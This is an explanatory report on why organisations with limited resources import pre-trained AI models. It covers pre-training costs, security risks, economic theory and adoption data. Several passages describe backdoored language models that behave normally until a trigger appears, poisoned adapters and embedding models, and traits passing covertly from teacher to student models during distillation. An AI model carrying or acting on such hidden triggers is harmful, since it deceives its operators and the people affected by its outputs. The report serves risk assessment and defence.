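# Why organisations with limited resources build on other people's pre-trained AI models, and how the security risk can be bounded

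## What it means to build on another organisation's model

A pre-trained model is an AI model that has already been through its long and costly general training, so others can use it as it is or adapt it to their own tasks. Many companies, public agencies, armed forces and national AI programmes build on such models because they cannot make a good enough one themselves. A model used in this way is an imported model, whether its maker is foreign or domestic. Importing saves most of the work of training, but the importer then has a model in its systems that it did not make and cannot fully examine, and it often comes to depend on the maker long-term.

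### Pre-training, weights and fine-tuning

These models are neural networks, which are in effect very long calculations. Text or an image goes in as numbers, passes through layers of simple arithmetic, and comes out as a prediction, such as the next word in a sentence. Each connection between the layers has a strength, called a weight, and a large language model has billions of weights. A training program sets them automatically. It hides part of an example from the network, compares the network's guess with the hidden part, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next guess.

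Pre-training repeats that step over billions or trillions of examples. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples chosen for one use, such as a collection of X-ray images. It needs far less computing power but a lot of human labour, because people have to write, select or correct the examples. Makers usually do some fine-tuning before release so that the model follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests, and an importer can then do more. The model that an adapted version starts from is called its base model.

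An organisation can have a model's weights without understanding how the model works. In ordinary software, a programmer can usually find the lines that produce a given result. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025), a paper from an industry group, explains that a neural network has no equivalent lines, because what it has learned is spread across countless weights. An engineer can examine every weight and still not know how the model will respond to an untested prompt.

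### What a capability-limited organisation lacks

A capability-limited organisation is one that lacks the computing power, data, staff or time to train a model good enough for its task. An organisation can therefore be limited for one task but not another. A bank might easily train a small model to flag odd card payments but be unable to train one that can read a contract. An organisation that imports a model does not always need the best one available. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford brief on Chinese models (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), points out that for many applications the practical advantages of a freely adaptable model can outweigh a small gain in performance.

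Computing power is the most visible of the shortages, but an organisation with money can rent at least some, while data is harder to get. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), a paper from Sandia, a United States national laboratory, reports that collecting and labelling enough data is difficult and expensive for most organisations, which therefore fall back on public or commercial data sets. Organisations may also lack staff who have trained large models before and can tell why a training run is going wrong. Even well-funded organisations are short of time, because the data must be gathered and cleaned before pre-training can begin, and a failed run may have to start again.

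Each shortage leads to a different kind of outside help. *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (Wang, Hassan and Akhtar, 2022) describes users who take someone else's data set to avoid collecting their own, users who send their data to an outside computing platform for training, and users who lack the expertise for either and take a finished model. A finished model largely makes up for all of these shortages at once, but it also lets the user see the least of how the model was made.

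Suppose a public agency wants a model to summarise case files for the officials who decide the cases. The files hold names, addresses, medical details and family histories. The agency has a small technical team that runs its databases and servers competently but has never trained a language model. It owns plenty of text, but case files lack the breadth a model needs to learn general language, and few of them come with a good summary to learn from. The agency also has no large stock of chips, and it wants the tool within the year. It therefore cannot pre-train its own model and has to decide what to import and in what form.

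### The ways of importing

The simplest choice is a hosted model, whose weights stay on the servers of the supplier or a cloud company. The agency's software sends a case file and an instruction over the network and receives a summary. The agency controls what it sends, how it words the instruction and what its officials do with the answer. Some suppliers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, though customers can still use the result only through the supplier's service. The agency cannot see the weights or the training data, and it may have no sure way of telling whether the model it is using today is the one it tested last month. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) count it as a safety advantage of closed models that the developer can monitor their use, patch them, go back to an earlier version or withdraw them.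 These powers benefit customers when a version is dangerous, but they also let a supplier change or remove a model that customers rely on without giving them a say.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The agency can run it unchanged on its own machines, and then it decides which version to use, when to replace it, who may use it and whether the machine is connected to the internet. It can test the exact copy its officials will use as often as it likes, and that copy will not change unless the agency replaces it. However, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains that most such releases leave out the training data and the training process, which is why "open-weight" describes them better than "open source". (The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases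 open-weight models.) The framework also notes that the largest models take substantial computing power and expertise to run, so a small team may have to settle for a smaller model or pay a cloud company to run a large one. If it pays a cloud company, the agency is using a hosted model again, and its case files go to that company, though not to the model's developer. If the company drops the service, the agency can look for another that offers the same weights.

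If the summaries are clumsy or miss what officials need, the agency can fine-tune the open-weight model on examples that its own staff have written. It chooses those examples and can compare the model before and after. It cannot easily see how much of the old behaviour survives, because fine-tuning adjusts the existing weights without clearing them first. Tse and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning on even ordinary, harmless data sets can weaken a model's safeguards.

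Many importers skip this work and download a version that somebody else has already fine-tuned, so they rely on two or more makers. Casper and colleagues observe that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, sometimes across several countries, and that a single participant can introduce harmful behaviour along the way. Some modifications are distributed as adapters, small files of extra weights that a user adds to a base model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that a harmful adapter can change the whole system's behaviour while leaving the base weights unchanged. A check on the base model alone would therefore miss it. This is why provenance matters, that is, the record of who made a model, which base model and data they used, and what anyone has changed since.

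An imported model can also sit inside a model that an organisation regards as its own. For example, an image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers. Its first layers pick out edges and simple shapes, and its deeper layers combine these into objects. Because this is useful for almost any task with pictures, a developer can take a ready-made encoder and train only the layers that come after it. The agency's nearest equivalent would be an embedding model, which turns passages of text into numbers so that software can find the relevant pages of a thick file before another model summarises them. The builder controls everything around the component but can see little of what the component discards, and that information never reaches the parts the builder trained or tested. The Coalition for Secure AI gives the example of a poisoned embedding model that fetches wrong or harmful material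 for particular queries. It also wants developers to document every pre-trained component and that component's own dependencies. Without such a record, an organisation can sincerely claim to have trained a model "in-house" when part of it was imported.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The agency could send a few thousand files to a large hosted model, collect the summaries and fine-tune a small model on them. It would then hold the small model's weights without having loaded any file from the teacher's maker. It would choose which files to send and could discard summaries that looked wrong. In practice the student is often an open-weight model itself, so the agency would be importing both the teacher's outputs and the student's original weights.

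A student model can pick up unwanted traits from its teacher even when someone has read through the teacher's answers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes an effect that Cloud and colleagues first showed. Researchers give a teacher a trait, such as a love of cats, have it continue sequences of numbers, and fine-tune a student on the results. The student can then acquire the trait too. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that this can happen even after researchers filter out everything that refers to the trait. Both papers report that the effect appears mainly when teacher and student come from the same starting model, though the first also cites recent work in which traits passed between different models when the questions covered a broad range of subjects. As far as anyone knows, an agency that distils from one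 model family into another therefore runs a smaller risk of this kind, but there is probably still some risk.

### Four things that can go wrong

Importing a model reduces security in four ways. One is hidden behaviour in the weights, which is anything the model does that the importer did not ask for and would not come across in ordinary use. The clearest case is a backdoor, which Wang and colleagues describe as a change that lets the model work normally until its input contains a particular signal, the trigger. At the agency, a backdoored model might write sound summaries for months but leave out the complaints whenever a file named a certain contractor. Hidden behaviour can also be unintended. A model that summarises files in a minority language less fully than the rest also does harm, even though its maker may never have noticed.

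A more familiar attack is to put malicious code in the model's files. Some file formats can hold instructions as well as numbers, and the computer carries out those instructions when it loads the model. Scripts that come with the model can also contain malicious code. Smith and Ingram treat this attack separately from a poisoned model. The code can steal passwords before the model produces any output, even if the model itself is excellent. A file format that holds only numbers shuts out this kind of code, but the model's weights can still contain a backdoor.

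Data is exposed when information that the importer feeds to a model, or uses to fine-tune it, reaches outsiders. A hosted model always involves some exposure, because the supplier's servers have to process the case file to summarise it. Even if the supplier guards the file well, the agency depends on the supplier's staff and security, and on the law of the country where the servers are. Data can also leak from the model itself. Smith and Ingram describe attacks that recover training data from a finished model, so a model that the agency has fine-tuned on real case files is also confidential, and the agency should think hard before sharing it.

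Loss of access or support means that a supplier withdraws or alters a model, cuts off a customer or stops fixing faults. Nobody can recall an open-weight model that the agency has already downloaded, but nobody is obliged to fix it. If the developer publishes a corrected version, the agency must notice and install it. Future releases are also uncertain. Meinhardt and colleagues say there is no guarantee that the Chinese government will continue to support open-weight development. Lock-in, the difficulty of leaving a supplier or model once systems have been built around it, makes any loss of access or support more harmful.

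The table below assumes that the importer runs downloaded models on its own servers and that the teacher in distillation is a hosted model.

| Way of importing | Hidden behaviour | Malicious code in the files | Exposure of data | Loss of access or support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Yes | Little: no model file to load | Yes, to the host | Both |
| Open-weight model, unchanged | Yes | Yes | Largely removed | Support only |
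| Open-weight model, fine-tuned | Yes, old and possibly new | Yes, adapters included | Largely removed, unless the importer shares the result | Support; a new base model means fine-tuning again |
| Imported component | Yes, within its part of the work | Yes | Largely removed | Support; a replacement may mean retraining the rest |
| Distillation | In part: some traits can pass to the student | None from the teacher; yes from a downloaded student | Yes, for whatever goes to the teacher | The student stays; the teacher may not |

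Open-weight models appeal to an organisation like the agency in large part because they limit who sees its data. If the model runs on the agency's own servers, its developer never receives the case files. The files could still leak, though, because one kind of security failure can lead to another. Malicious code in a model file could copy the case files and send them out, and so could a model with hidden behaviour if the agency had given it the means to send messages or open web pages. Disconnecting the machine from the internet closes most of those routes, but it doesn't stop a backdoor in the weights from affecting the summaries, since the backdoor works equally well on the agency's server and the developer's.

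## Economic theory: why limited organisations import models and what security costs

Training a language model good enough for the agency's case files would cost several million dollars in computing power alone, whereas the computing power to adapt an existing model would cost less than a hundred dollars. This gap explains much of the pressure to import other people's models. It also means an organisation can spend a good deal on security and still spend less than it would on training its own model.

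### Training a model compared with adapting one

A common way to estimate the computing work of training is to multiply the number of parameters, or weights, in a model by the number of training tokens and then by six. A token is a short piece of text, on average a little less than an English word. For each weight and each token, the computer does one multiplication and one addition to make the prediction, then about four more operations to work out how to adjust the weight. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI used this approximation in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020).

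For a mid-sized model with 30 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text, the rule gives 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations. An Nvidia H100, a chip that many cloud companies rent out, can sustain perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in a well-run job, around 40% of its theoretical peak. Pre-training would therefore take about 1.25 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour), or 52 days on a thousand chips. Fine-tuning the same model on 100 million tokens needs 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 12.5 GPU-hours. The whole difference comes from the amount of text, which is 100,000 times larger in pre-training.

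GPU rental prices are less certain than the arithmetic. In mid-October 2026, an index of actual transactions was at $2.74 per GPU-hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). The cloud company Nebius raised its price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October (Asianet Newsable, *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*). Amazon lists $5.97 for capacity that customers pay for in advance (IntuitionLabs, *H100 Rental Prices Compared*, 2025, updated October 2026).

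| Price per GPU-hour | Pre-training, 1.25 million GPU-hours | Fine-tuning, 12.5 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| $2.74 (transactions) | $3.4 million | $34 |
| $3.53 (median advertised) | $4.4 million | $44 |
| $4.50 (Nebius) | $5.6 million | $56 |
| $5.97 (Amazon, prepaid) | $7.5 million | $75 |

These offers are for slightly different products. S&P Global Energy, which publishes daily price assessments for rented chips, notes that prices vary with the chip's generation, the provider, the type of service and the contract. Prices also change quickly. Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* cites data showing a 63% rise in H100 rents over one month, so an organisation planning a long training run may not know what it will pay.

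The table covers only one successful run. It leaves out the staff, the collection and cleaning of 10 trillion tokens, the smaller experiments that come first and any failed runs. It also understates the cost of fine-tuning. The 100 million tokens might be 2,000 case files of 10,000 tokens each, shown to the model five times. If an official takes half an hour to write or correct each summary, at $40 an hour, the examples cost $40,000, roughly a thousand times as much as the chips. Still, the agency can find $40,000 and a few officials, but it probably can't find several million dollars and a team that has trained large models before.

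The most capable models cost far more to train. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* estimated that training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B cost about $170 million. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend held. It put chips and staff at tens of millions of dollars each for GPT-4 and Gemini, which suggests that the chip-only figures in the table could understate the full cost by half or more.

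### What a published training cost can leave out

Some published figures make training look much cheaper. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that training its V3 model took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about $5.6 million at an assumed $2 an hour. The reported hours are plausible. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of six implies about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on each chip, a little below the speed assumed above. DeepSeek's technical report states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments.

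In September 2026, three US agencies criticised the $5.6 million figure for a different omission. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) calls the figure misleading because it excludes the true cost of data that DeepSeek obtained by distilling American models. The advisory accuses six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens in this way since at least late 2024, in breach of the suppliers' terms of use and probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

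The advisory's list of the models that DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model of January 2025, includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. GPT-5 can't have contributed to the original V3 or R1, though it might have contributed to later versions, and this makes the advisory weaker evidence about the two models. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, also on the list, are old enough to have contributed to the originals. DeepSeek's researchers told the reviewers of their 2025 *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but accepted that its base model had probably absorbed some AI-written text from the web.

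If the agencies are right, the fees for the borrowed text are the smallest part of what the $5.6 million figure omits. Ten billion tokens at an assumed $15 per million would cost $150,000, less than 3% of that figure. Developing the teacher model that wrote them might have cost hundreds of times as much. A national programme that budgets $5.6 million because DeepSeek managed with that amount could find that it also needs a strong teacher model and permission to train on its output.

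The proposed defences could also affect ordinary importers. The agencies advise American suppliers to alter their answers subtly when they suspect malicious distillation, and Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* adds that suppliers can move suspected users to a less capable model without telling them. One warning sign is a new subscription that quickly reaches its maximum use. An importing agency that sent several thousand case files in its first week would look much the same, and might then get worse summaries without knowing why.

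### Make or buy

Ronald Coase argued in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) that firms make some things themselves because buying has costs beyond the price. The firm has to find a supplier, negotiate a contract and make sure the supplier keeps to it. It makes a thing itself when organising the work internally costs less than all of that. Pre-training strongly favours buying, because a developer can train a model once and spread the cost over thousands of users, while the agency would have to bear all of it.

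In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), Oliver Williamson described buyers who start with many possible suppliers, invest in equipment or skills that suit only the one they chose, and are then in a weak position when that supplier asks for better terms. Economists call this hold-up. Williamson expected firms to buy general products and to keep in-house the work that requires a lot of specialised investment.

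A pre-trained model is a very general product, while the example summaries, the tests and the connection to the case database are specific to the agency. Williamson's reasoning suggests that the agency should import the model, adapt it in-house, and build the specific parts to work with more than one supplier's model.

*Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) formalises this relationship as a game between two players. A generalist develops a model to some level of performance, and a specialist improves it for one field. Before either invests, they agree on how to divide the revenue. If the product earns r and the generalist's share is δ, the generalist receives δr minus its costs and the specialist receives (1 − δ)r minus its own. Each then invests only as much as its share justifies.

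Suppose that each player's cost rises with the square of the improvement it makes, that a given improvement costs the specialist half as much as it costs the generalist, and that revenue equals performance. If the generalist takes all the revenue, the specialist has no reason to contribute, and Laufer and colleagues' formulas give a performance of 0.5. The generalist earns 0.5, spends 0.25 and keeps 0.25. If the generalist gives up a third of the revenue, the specialist starts to contribute, performance rises to 0.67 and the generalist keeps 0.33. So even a generalist that could dictate the terms would choose to share. It would take all the revenue, however, if improvements cost the specialist at least as much as they cost the generalist.

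The paper finds that when there are many specialists, some contribute by improving the model before selling it, some free-ride by selling it as it is, and others abstain. The agency sells nothing, but its options are similar: it can fine-tune an open-weight model, use one unchanged or go on writing summaries by hand.

The game describes a negotiated partnership better than a download. A specialist's bargaining power comes from its ability to walk away, but a developer with thousands of users would hardly notice losing one small agency, so the agency has little chance of negotiating better security. The game also leaves out security. Revenue depends only on performance, so neither player gains by spending money on a risk that customers can't see. Real markets may be similar in this respect.

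### When importing is worth the risk

The agency's choice comes down to an inequality. It should import if

G + S > p₁D₁ + p₂D₂ + p₃D₃ + p₄D₄ + C + L

G is the value of what the imported model can do beyond the best tool the agency could build itself, and S is the money saved by not building that tool. The four products on the right are the expected damage from hidden behaviour, malicious code, data exposure, and loss of access or support. In each product, p is the probability of the loss and D is the damage the loss would do. C is the cost of checks, and L is the cost of leaving the model later.

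The probabilities should include only the risk that importing adds, because in-house models have flaws too. A small team can train on poisoned public data without noticing, and it has fewer people to test the result than a large developer. Importing might even reduce the risk of accidental faults. An in-house model mainly protects the agency from deliberate interference by a supplier and from tampering between the supplier and the agency.

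In this example, the agency fine-tunes an open-weight model and runs it itself for three years. Every number is an illustrative assumption except the chip price of $2.74 an hour. The agency handles 60,000 files a year. A simple in-house tool that picks out names and dates would save officials five minutes a file, and the imported model would save 20. The imported model costs $350,000 over the three years, including $72,000 for one chip running day and night and $40,000 for the example summaries. The rest pays for technical staff.

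| Term | Assumption | Three-year value |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gained | 15 more minutes saved on each of 180,000 files, at $40 an hour | $1,800,000 |
| Cost saved | $550,000 for the in-house tool, less $350,000 | $200,000 |
| Hidden behaviour | 1% chance of $40 million in damage | $400,000 |
| Malicious code | 1% chance of $5 million | $50,000 |
| Exposure of data | 0.5% chance of $10 million | $50,000 |
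| Loss of access or support | 30% chance of $200,000 | $60,000 |
| Checks | Staff time and outside testing | $140,000 |
| Leaving later | New tests and another round of fine-tuning | $100,000 |

Importing a model would bring the agency gains of $2 million at a cost of $800,000, so it should import one. It should not pre-train a comparable model, because the chips would cost at least $3.4 million, while saving 20 minutes on every file is worth $2.4 million over three years.

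Price matters less than one might expect in the choice between this arrangement and a hosted model. Ornn, which sells data on chip prices, estimates in *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* that the cheapest suitable open-weight model completes a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed model costs. But at an assumed $5 per million tokens, the agency's 600 million tokens a year would cost only $3,000 even from the closed model. Its own chip costs $24,000 a year and sits idle most of the time, whereas Ornn's very low estimates for self-hosting assume constant use. The agency therefore pays about $21,000 more a year to keep its case files away from a supplier. With $10 million at stake, this is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of exposure by a little over 0.2 percentage points.

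### Why an unknown probability favours limiting the damage

The least reliable number in the table is the 1% for hidden behaviour. Nobody knows how many popular models contain an undiscovered backdoor, and current tests can miss one. If the other figures stay the same, importing is worthwhile as long as this probability is below 4%. An official who considers 0.1%, 1% and 10% equally likely has an average estimate of 3.7%, just below that threshold. Raising the highest guess to 12% would push the average above it.

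The agency could limit the damage from a fault. The $40 million is the cost of reopening 10,000 decisions at $4,000 each. Officials could read the whole file before they refuse anyone a benefit, and compare a sample of summaries with the originals each month. This would take 5,000 hours a year and cost $600,000 over three years, a third of the value of the capability gained. The agency would then catch a fault after about 500 bad decisions, which would reduce the damage to $2 million. Importing is then worthwhile if the probability of a fault is below 50%.

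If the agency knew that the probability was 1%, these precautions would not be worth buying, since they would cost $600,000 to avoid an expected loss of $380,000. They pay for themselves only if the probability is above about 1.6%. The agency doesn't know the probability, but on the official's three guesses, the precautions raise the expected surplus from $120,000 to $926,000, because they avoid the most expected loss if the probability turns out to be high.

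A probability can't be greater than one, so the expected loss can't be greater than the damage. If an agency has limited the damage to $2 million, its expected loss is at most $2 million, however wrong its guess about the model. Another scan of the weights may well lower the probability, but the agency can't say what the probability was before the scan or what it is afterwards. It should probably still buy the cheap scans, especially for malicious code, which is easier to find than a backdoor.

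The limit holds only if officials keep reading the files. If the summaries are good for a year, busy officials may stop, and the possible damage would gradually rise back towards $40 million while the agency still records it as $2 million.

### Why the market may underprice security

The agency tries to account for the cost of a bad model, but its suppliers may have little reason to provide a good one. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains why, using the example of second-hand cars. A buyer who can't tell a sound car from a faulty one will pay only an average price. Owners of sound cars then keep them, the average car gets worse, and buyers offer even less. Similarly, a developer that spends millions on screening its training data produces weights that look the same as a careless rival's. If buyers won't pay more for the screening, the developer has a reason to cut it.

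Akerlof also discussed remedies, including guarantees and brand names. Free downloads rarely come with a guarantee, but a large AI developer has a brand that a proven backdoor could ruin. That risk probably does a lot to discourage deliberate sabotage by companies that also sell hosted models. It does less to prevent faults that are hard to discover or trace to their source, and someone who uploads a modified model under an invented name has no reputation to lose. Akerlof's theory is therefore more convincing for anonymous modified versions than for models that come straight from a well-known maker.

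Competition between importers can have the same effect. Suppose two companies would each earn 10 if both spent three months checking a model before launch. If only one skips the checks, it earns 14 and its rival earns 6, but skipping also brings expected losses of 2, which leaves the first company with 12. If both skip, they split the market evenly and each has 8 after expected losses. Each company does better by skipping whatever its rival does (12 against 10, or 8 against 6), so both skip and end up worse off than if both had checked.

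The result depends on who pays for the harm. If the companies also had to compensate their customers, and the expected loss from skipping the check rose from 2 to 5, checking would be the better choice in every case (10 against 9, or 6 against 5). Being first isn't always such an advantage, since a later company can learn from an early one's mistakes. A public agency that summarises its own files has no rival to beat, though a minister may set it a deadline.

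A further problem can arise when many organisations use the same model. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that firms choosing job candidates can make worse decisions overall when they all use the same algorithm than when each relies on its own judgement, even if the algorithm is more accurate than any single firm. Firms that judge independently make different mistakes, so a good candidate whom one firm overlooks may still be hired by another.

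The same holds for security failures. Suppose 100 agencies each face a 1% chance that a hidden fault in their model causes harm. The expected number of failures is one, whether they use unrelated models or share a base model that fails either everywhere or nowhere. But even ten failures together are almost impossible with unrelated models, while the shared model has a 1% chance of failing at all 100 agencies at once. Every agency would then need the same few experts and the same replacement. An agency's own inequality does not capture this difference, because its own probability and damage look the same in both cases.

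A shared base model doesn't always produce shared failures, however. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) tested this by measuring how often the same people received bad outcomes from several systems. Sharing training data reliably made this more common. Sharing a base model had mixed effects, which depended heavily on how developers had adapted it. The experiments covered errors and unfair outcomes, not backdoors, so they don't show how often a planted fault would survive in all the adapted versions.

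Shared models are also examined by more people. If this scrutiny cut the chance of a fault from 1% to 0.2%, the 100 agencies would expect a fifth as many failures, and the chance of all failing together would be 0.2%. This seems a strong argument for sharing when the risk is ordinary bugs or unsafe files. It is weaker for backdoors, because thousands of people can use a model every day without typing the trigger. Each user may also assume that somebody else has checked the model, and attackers gain more by targeting a popular one. On balance, an individual agency is likely to be safer with a well-known model, but a government that buys for 100 agencies has good reason to keep a second one in use.

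### Free weights and the cost of leaving

Lock-in gives a supplier power over price. If leaving would cost a customer $100,000, the supplier can charge up to $100,000 more than its competitors before the customer would save money by switching. Suppliers know this, so they compete to sign up customers with low prices or free products and recover the money later. Farrell and Klemperer, in a 2007 survey of the theory, call this pattern "bargains-then-ripoffs". If the agency had built its work around a hosted model at $3,000 a year, and leaving would cost $100,000 with three years to go, the supplier could raise the price to about $36,000 a year without losing the agency as a customer.

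Nobody can raise the price of an open-weight model that the agency already has, but the law professor Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, published in *Lawfare*, that the dependence moves to the things around the model file. Sharma compares China's free models with the cheap credit that helped Huawei sell telephone networks. American officials feared spying and a wartime kill switch, but there is no publicly confirmed case of a state using a Huawei backdoor for espionage. The proven cost was that of removing the equipment. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to take Chinese equipment out of rural American networks and later had to find another $3 billion, and the work is still unfinished.

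For AI, Sharma points to the paid services that come with free weights. Alibaba gives away its Qwen models and sells the cloud computing to run them. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is free to download, but large hosting businesses must negotiate a separate agreement. DeepSeek has released a model in a little-known data format that it said was designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. Customers also come back for the next release, which the developer may withhold. Beijing is reportedly considering export controls on China's most advanced weights.

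Sharma concedes that the dependence is "shallow" today, that moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days, and that Southeast Asia's main regional models deliberately mix American and Chinese bases. Sharma also concedes that American companies use the same methods, and that Meta's Llama licence has a restrictive commercial clause of its own. The comparison with Huawei is weakest for the weights themselves, since a user can copy them and run them on another company's machines.

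The low cost of fine-tuning is another reason to doubt that the weights cause much lock-in. The agency owns its 2,000 example summaries and can use them to train any base model. Fine-tuning a new one would cost $34 in chip time, plus the cost of testing the result. The costs that could grow come from software built for one family of chips, staff who know only that software, and contracts for cloud services. Sharma's evidence on these costs is mostly about what suppliers are trying to do, and it doesn't yet show that many customers are locked in.

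Some importers need the next release more than others. The agency needs sound summaries, and if this year's model writes them, the agency can ignore next year's as long as somebody keeps the software around the model secure. A national programme that has promised its citizens a model close to the world's best has to go back to the supplier for each new release.

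## Surveys, usage data and company disclosures: who imports models and why

Importing models is common even among organisations with plenty of money. About half of the AI practitioners in a 2023 survey were fine-tuning someone else's model, and by 2026 companies worth tens of billions of dollars were running customer service and programming tools on downloaded weights. Those companies cited performance, price, speed and the freedom to adapt a model. The agency is pushed towards importing by shortages of chips and of people who have trained a large model. Those shortages are harder to find in this evidence, partly because the organisations that suffer most from them rarely appear in it.

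### Surveys and interviews

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who worked on AI in industry 43 questions. To learn whether the attacks that academics study could happen in real companies, they asked who could access a project's data and model, and whether the project reused outside models. Among participants, 48.1% fine-tuned third-party models and 24.3% used no third-party models. The other 27.6% gave a different answer or none.

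The researchers recruited participants between April and July 2023, mostly through social media, personal contacts and online groups for AI engineers. About a third of the participants worked in companies with fewer than 50 staff, and 28% in companies with more than 1,000. Three-quarters of the companies had their headquarters in North America or Europe. The researchers excluded people who said they worked only with a tool such as ChatGPT, which removed many people who import a hosted model without modifying it. Nobody at the agency has trained a language model, so its staff would probably not have taken part either. The 48.1% figure is therefore of little use for judging how organisations in general use hosted models, and it predates the release of today's main open-weight language models.

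To plant a backdoor through the training data and then use it, an attacker has to tamper with the data and later send the finished model an input that contains the trigger. Only 4.7% of survey participants said that outsiders could reach both the training data and the model's inputs. But ten times as many were fine-tuning outside models, and Grosse and colleagues note that an attacker who corrupts such a model beforehand doesn't need to touch the importer's data. Of the 32 academic papers on backdoors that they compared with practice, 12 studied a victim who fine-tunes someone else's model. The survey counted opportunities for an attack, so it doesn't show how many of the imported models were harmful.

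Interviews give a better idea of how engineers choose models. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (Jiang et al., 2023) reports interviews with 12 engineers who reuse models from Hugging Face, the largest model hub. They wanted to know who had made a model and from what, whether they could reproduce its published results, and whether it would run on their own systems. Often this information was missing, or the model performed worse than its maker claimed. Twelve interviews are too few to give percentages, but they suggest that engineers mainly check a model by trying it on their task, which will expose poor accuracy but not a backdoor whose trigger never comes up in the test.

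More recent adoption figures can be reported less carefully than those in either study. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, told *The Economist* in 2025 that 80% of the start-ups pitching to the firm with open-source models were using Chinese ones. CIW's *US startups adopt Chinese AI models for performance and cost gains* explains that only 20 to 30% of applicants used open models, so 16 to 24% of all applicants used Chinese ones. Yet the same article opens by stating that 80% of American AI start-ups use Chinese models. Even the corrected figure covers only companies seeking investment from one firm.

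### Downloads

Hugging Face records how often people download each model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. In the last year of that period, models from Chinese developers made up about 17% of downloads and models from American developers just under 16%. Much of the remainder were models published by individuals and volunteer groups, including people who republish a company's model in a compressed or adapted form. Meinhardt and colleagues reported in their Stanford brief that Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama in September 2025 as the most downloaded family of language models.

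A November 2026 congressional report puts the Chinese share much higher, at 41% of downloads over the preceding year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), an article on a small news site. Chinese models became more popular in the meantime, but some of the difference may come from counting methods, such as whether a third party's compressed copy of a Qwen model counts as Chinese.

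Download counts are a poor guide to deployment. A company can download a model once and copy it to a thousand servers, while an automated test can download the same file every night without ever serving a customer. The counts also don't distinguish a student who tries a model for an afternoon from a bank that builds a product on it. They are better evidence of which models engineers are trying out and which base models a fault would spread from.

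### Traffic through routers

Data from routers comes closer to measuring use. A router is a service that passes each request to the hosted model the customer has chosen, so a developer can use many suppliers through one account. The best known, OpenRouter, ranks models by the tokens that pass through its service, according to its *LLM Rankings*.

Chinese models averaged 11% of OpenRouter's traffic in 2025 and have exceeded 30% every week since early February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. Journal du Net's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques*, a French analysis of a year of OpenRouter data, found that Chinese models overtook American ones around 19 March and reached nearly two-thirds of use in July. Their share rose while total traffic grew about eighteenfold over eleven months. Free offers explain little of this rise, because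 free Chinese models made up only about 10% of traffic.

The most widely quoted figure, from the same congressional report, is that in August 2026, 60% of token requests from the United States went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models* (Uren, 2026), a column in the legal and security publication *Lawfare*, discusses the figure and its main gap, which is that router data doesn't cover models running on a company's own servers. According to the report, router data could therefore "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models.

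The router's data also has an error in the other direction, because many companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or through a large cloud company, and those requests don't pass through a router. Journal du Net points out that OpenAI has never been the leading developer on OpenRouter, probably because most of its customers use its own service. People who sign up for a router are also likely to compare prices and switch often. The router's data can't show whether the 60% is too low or too high for American companies as a whole.

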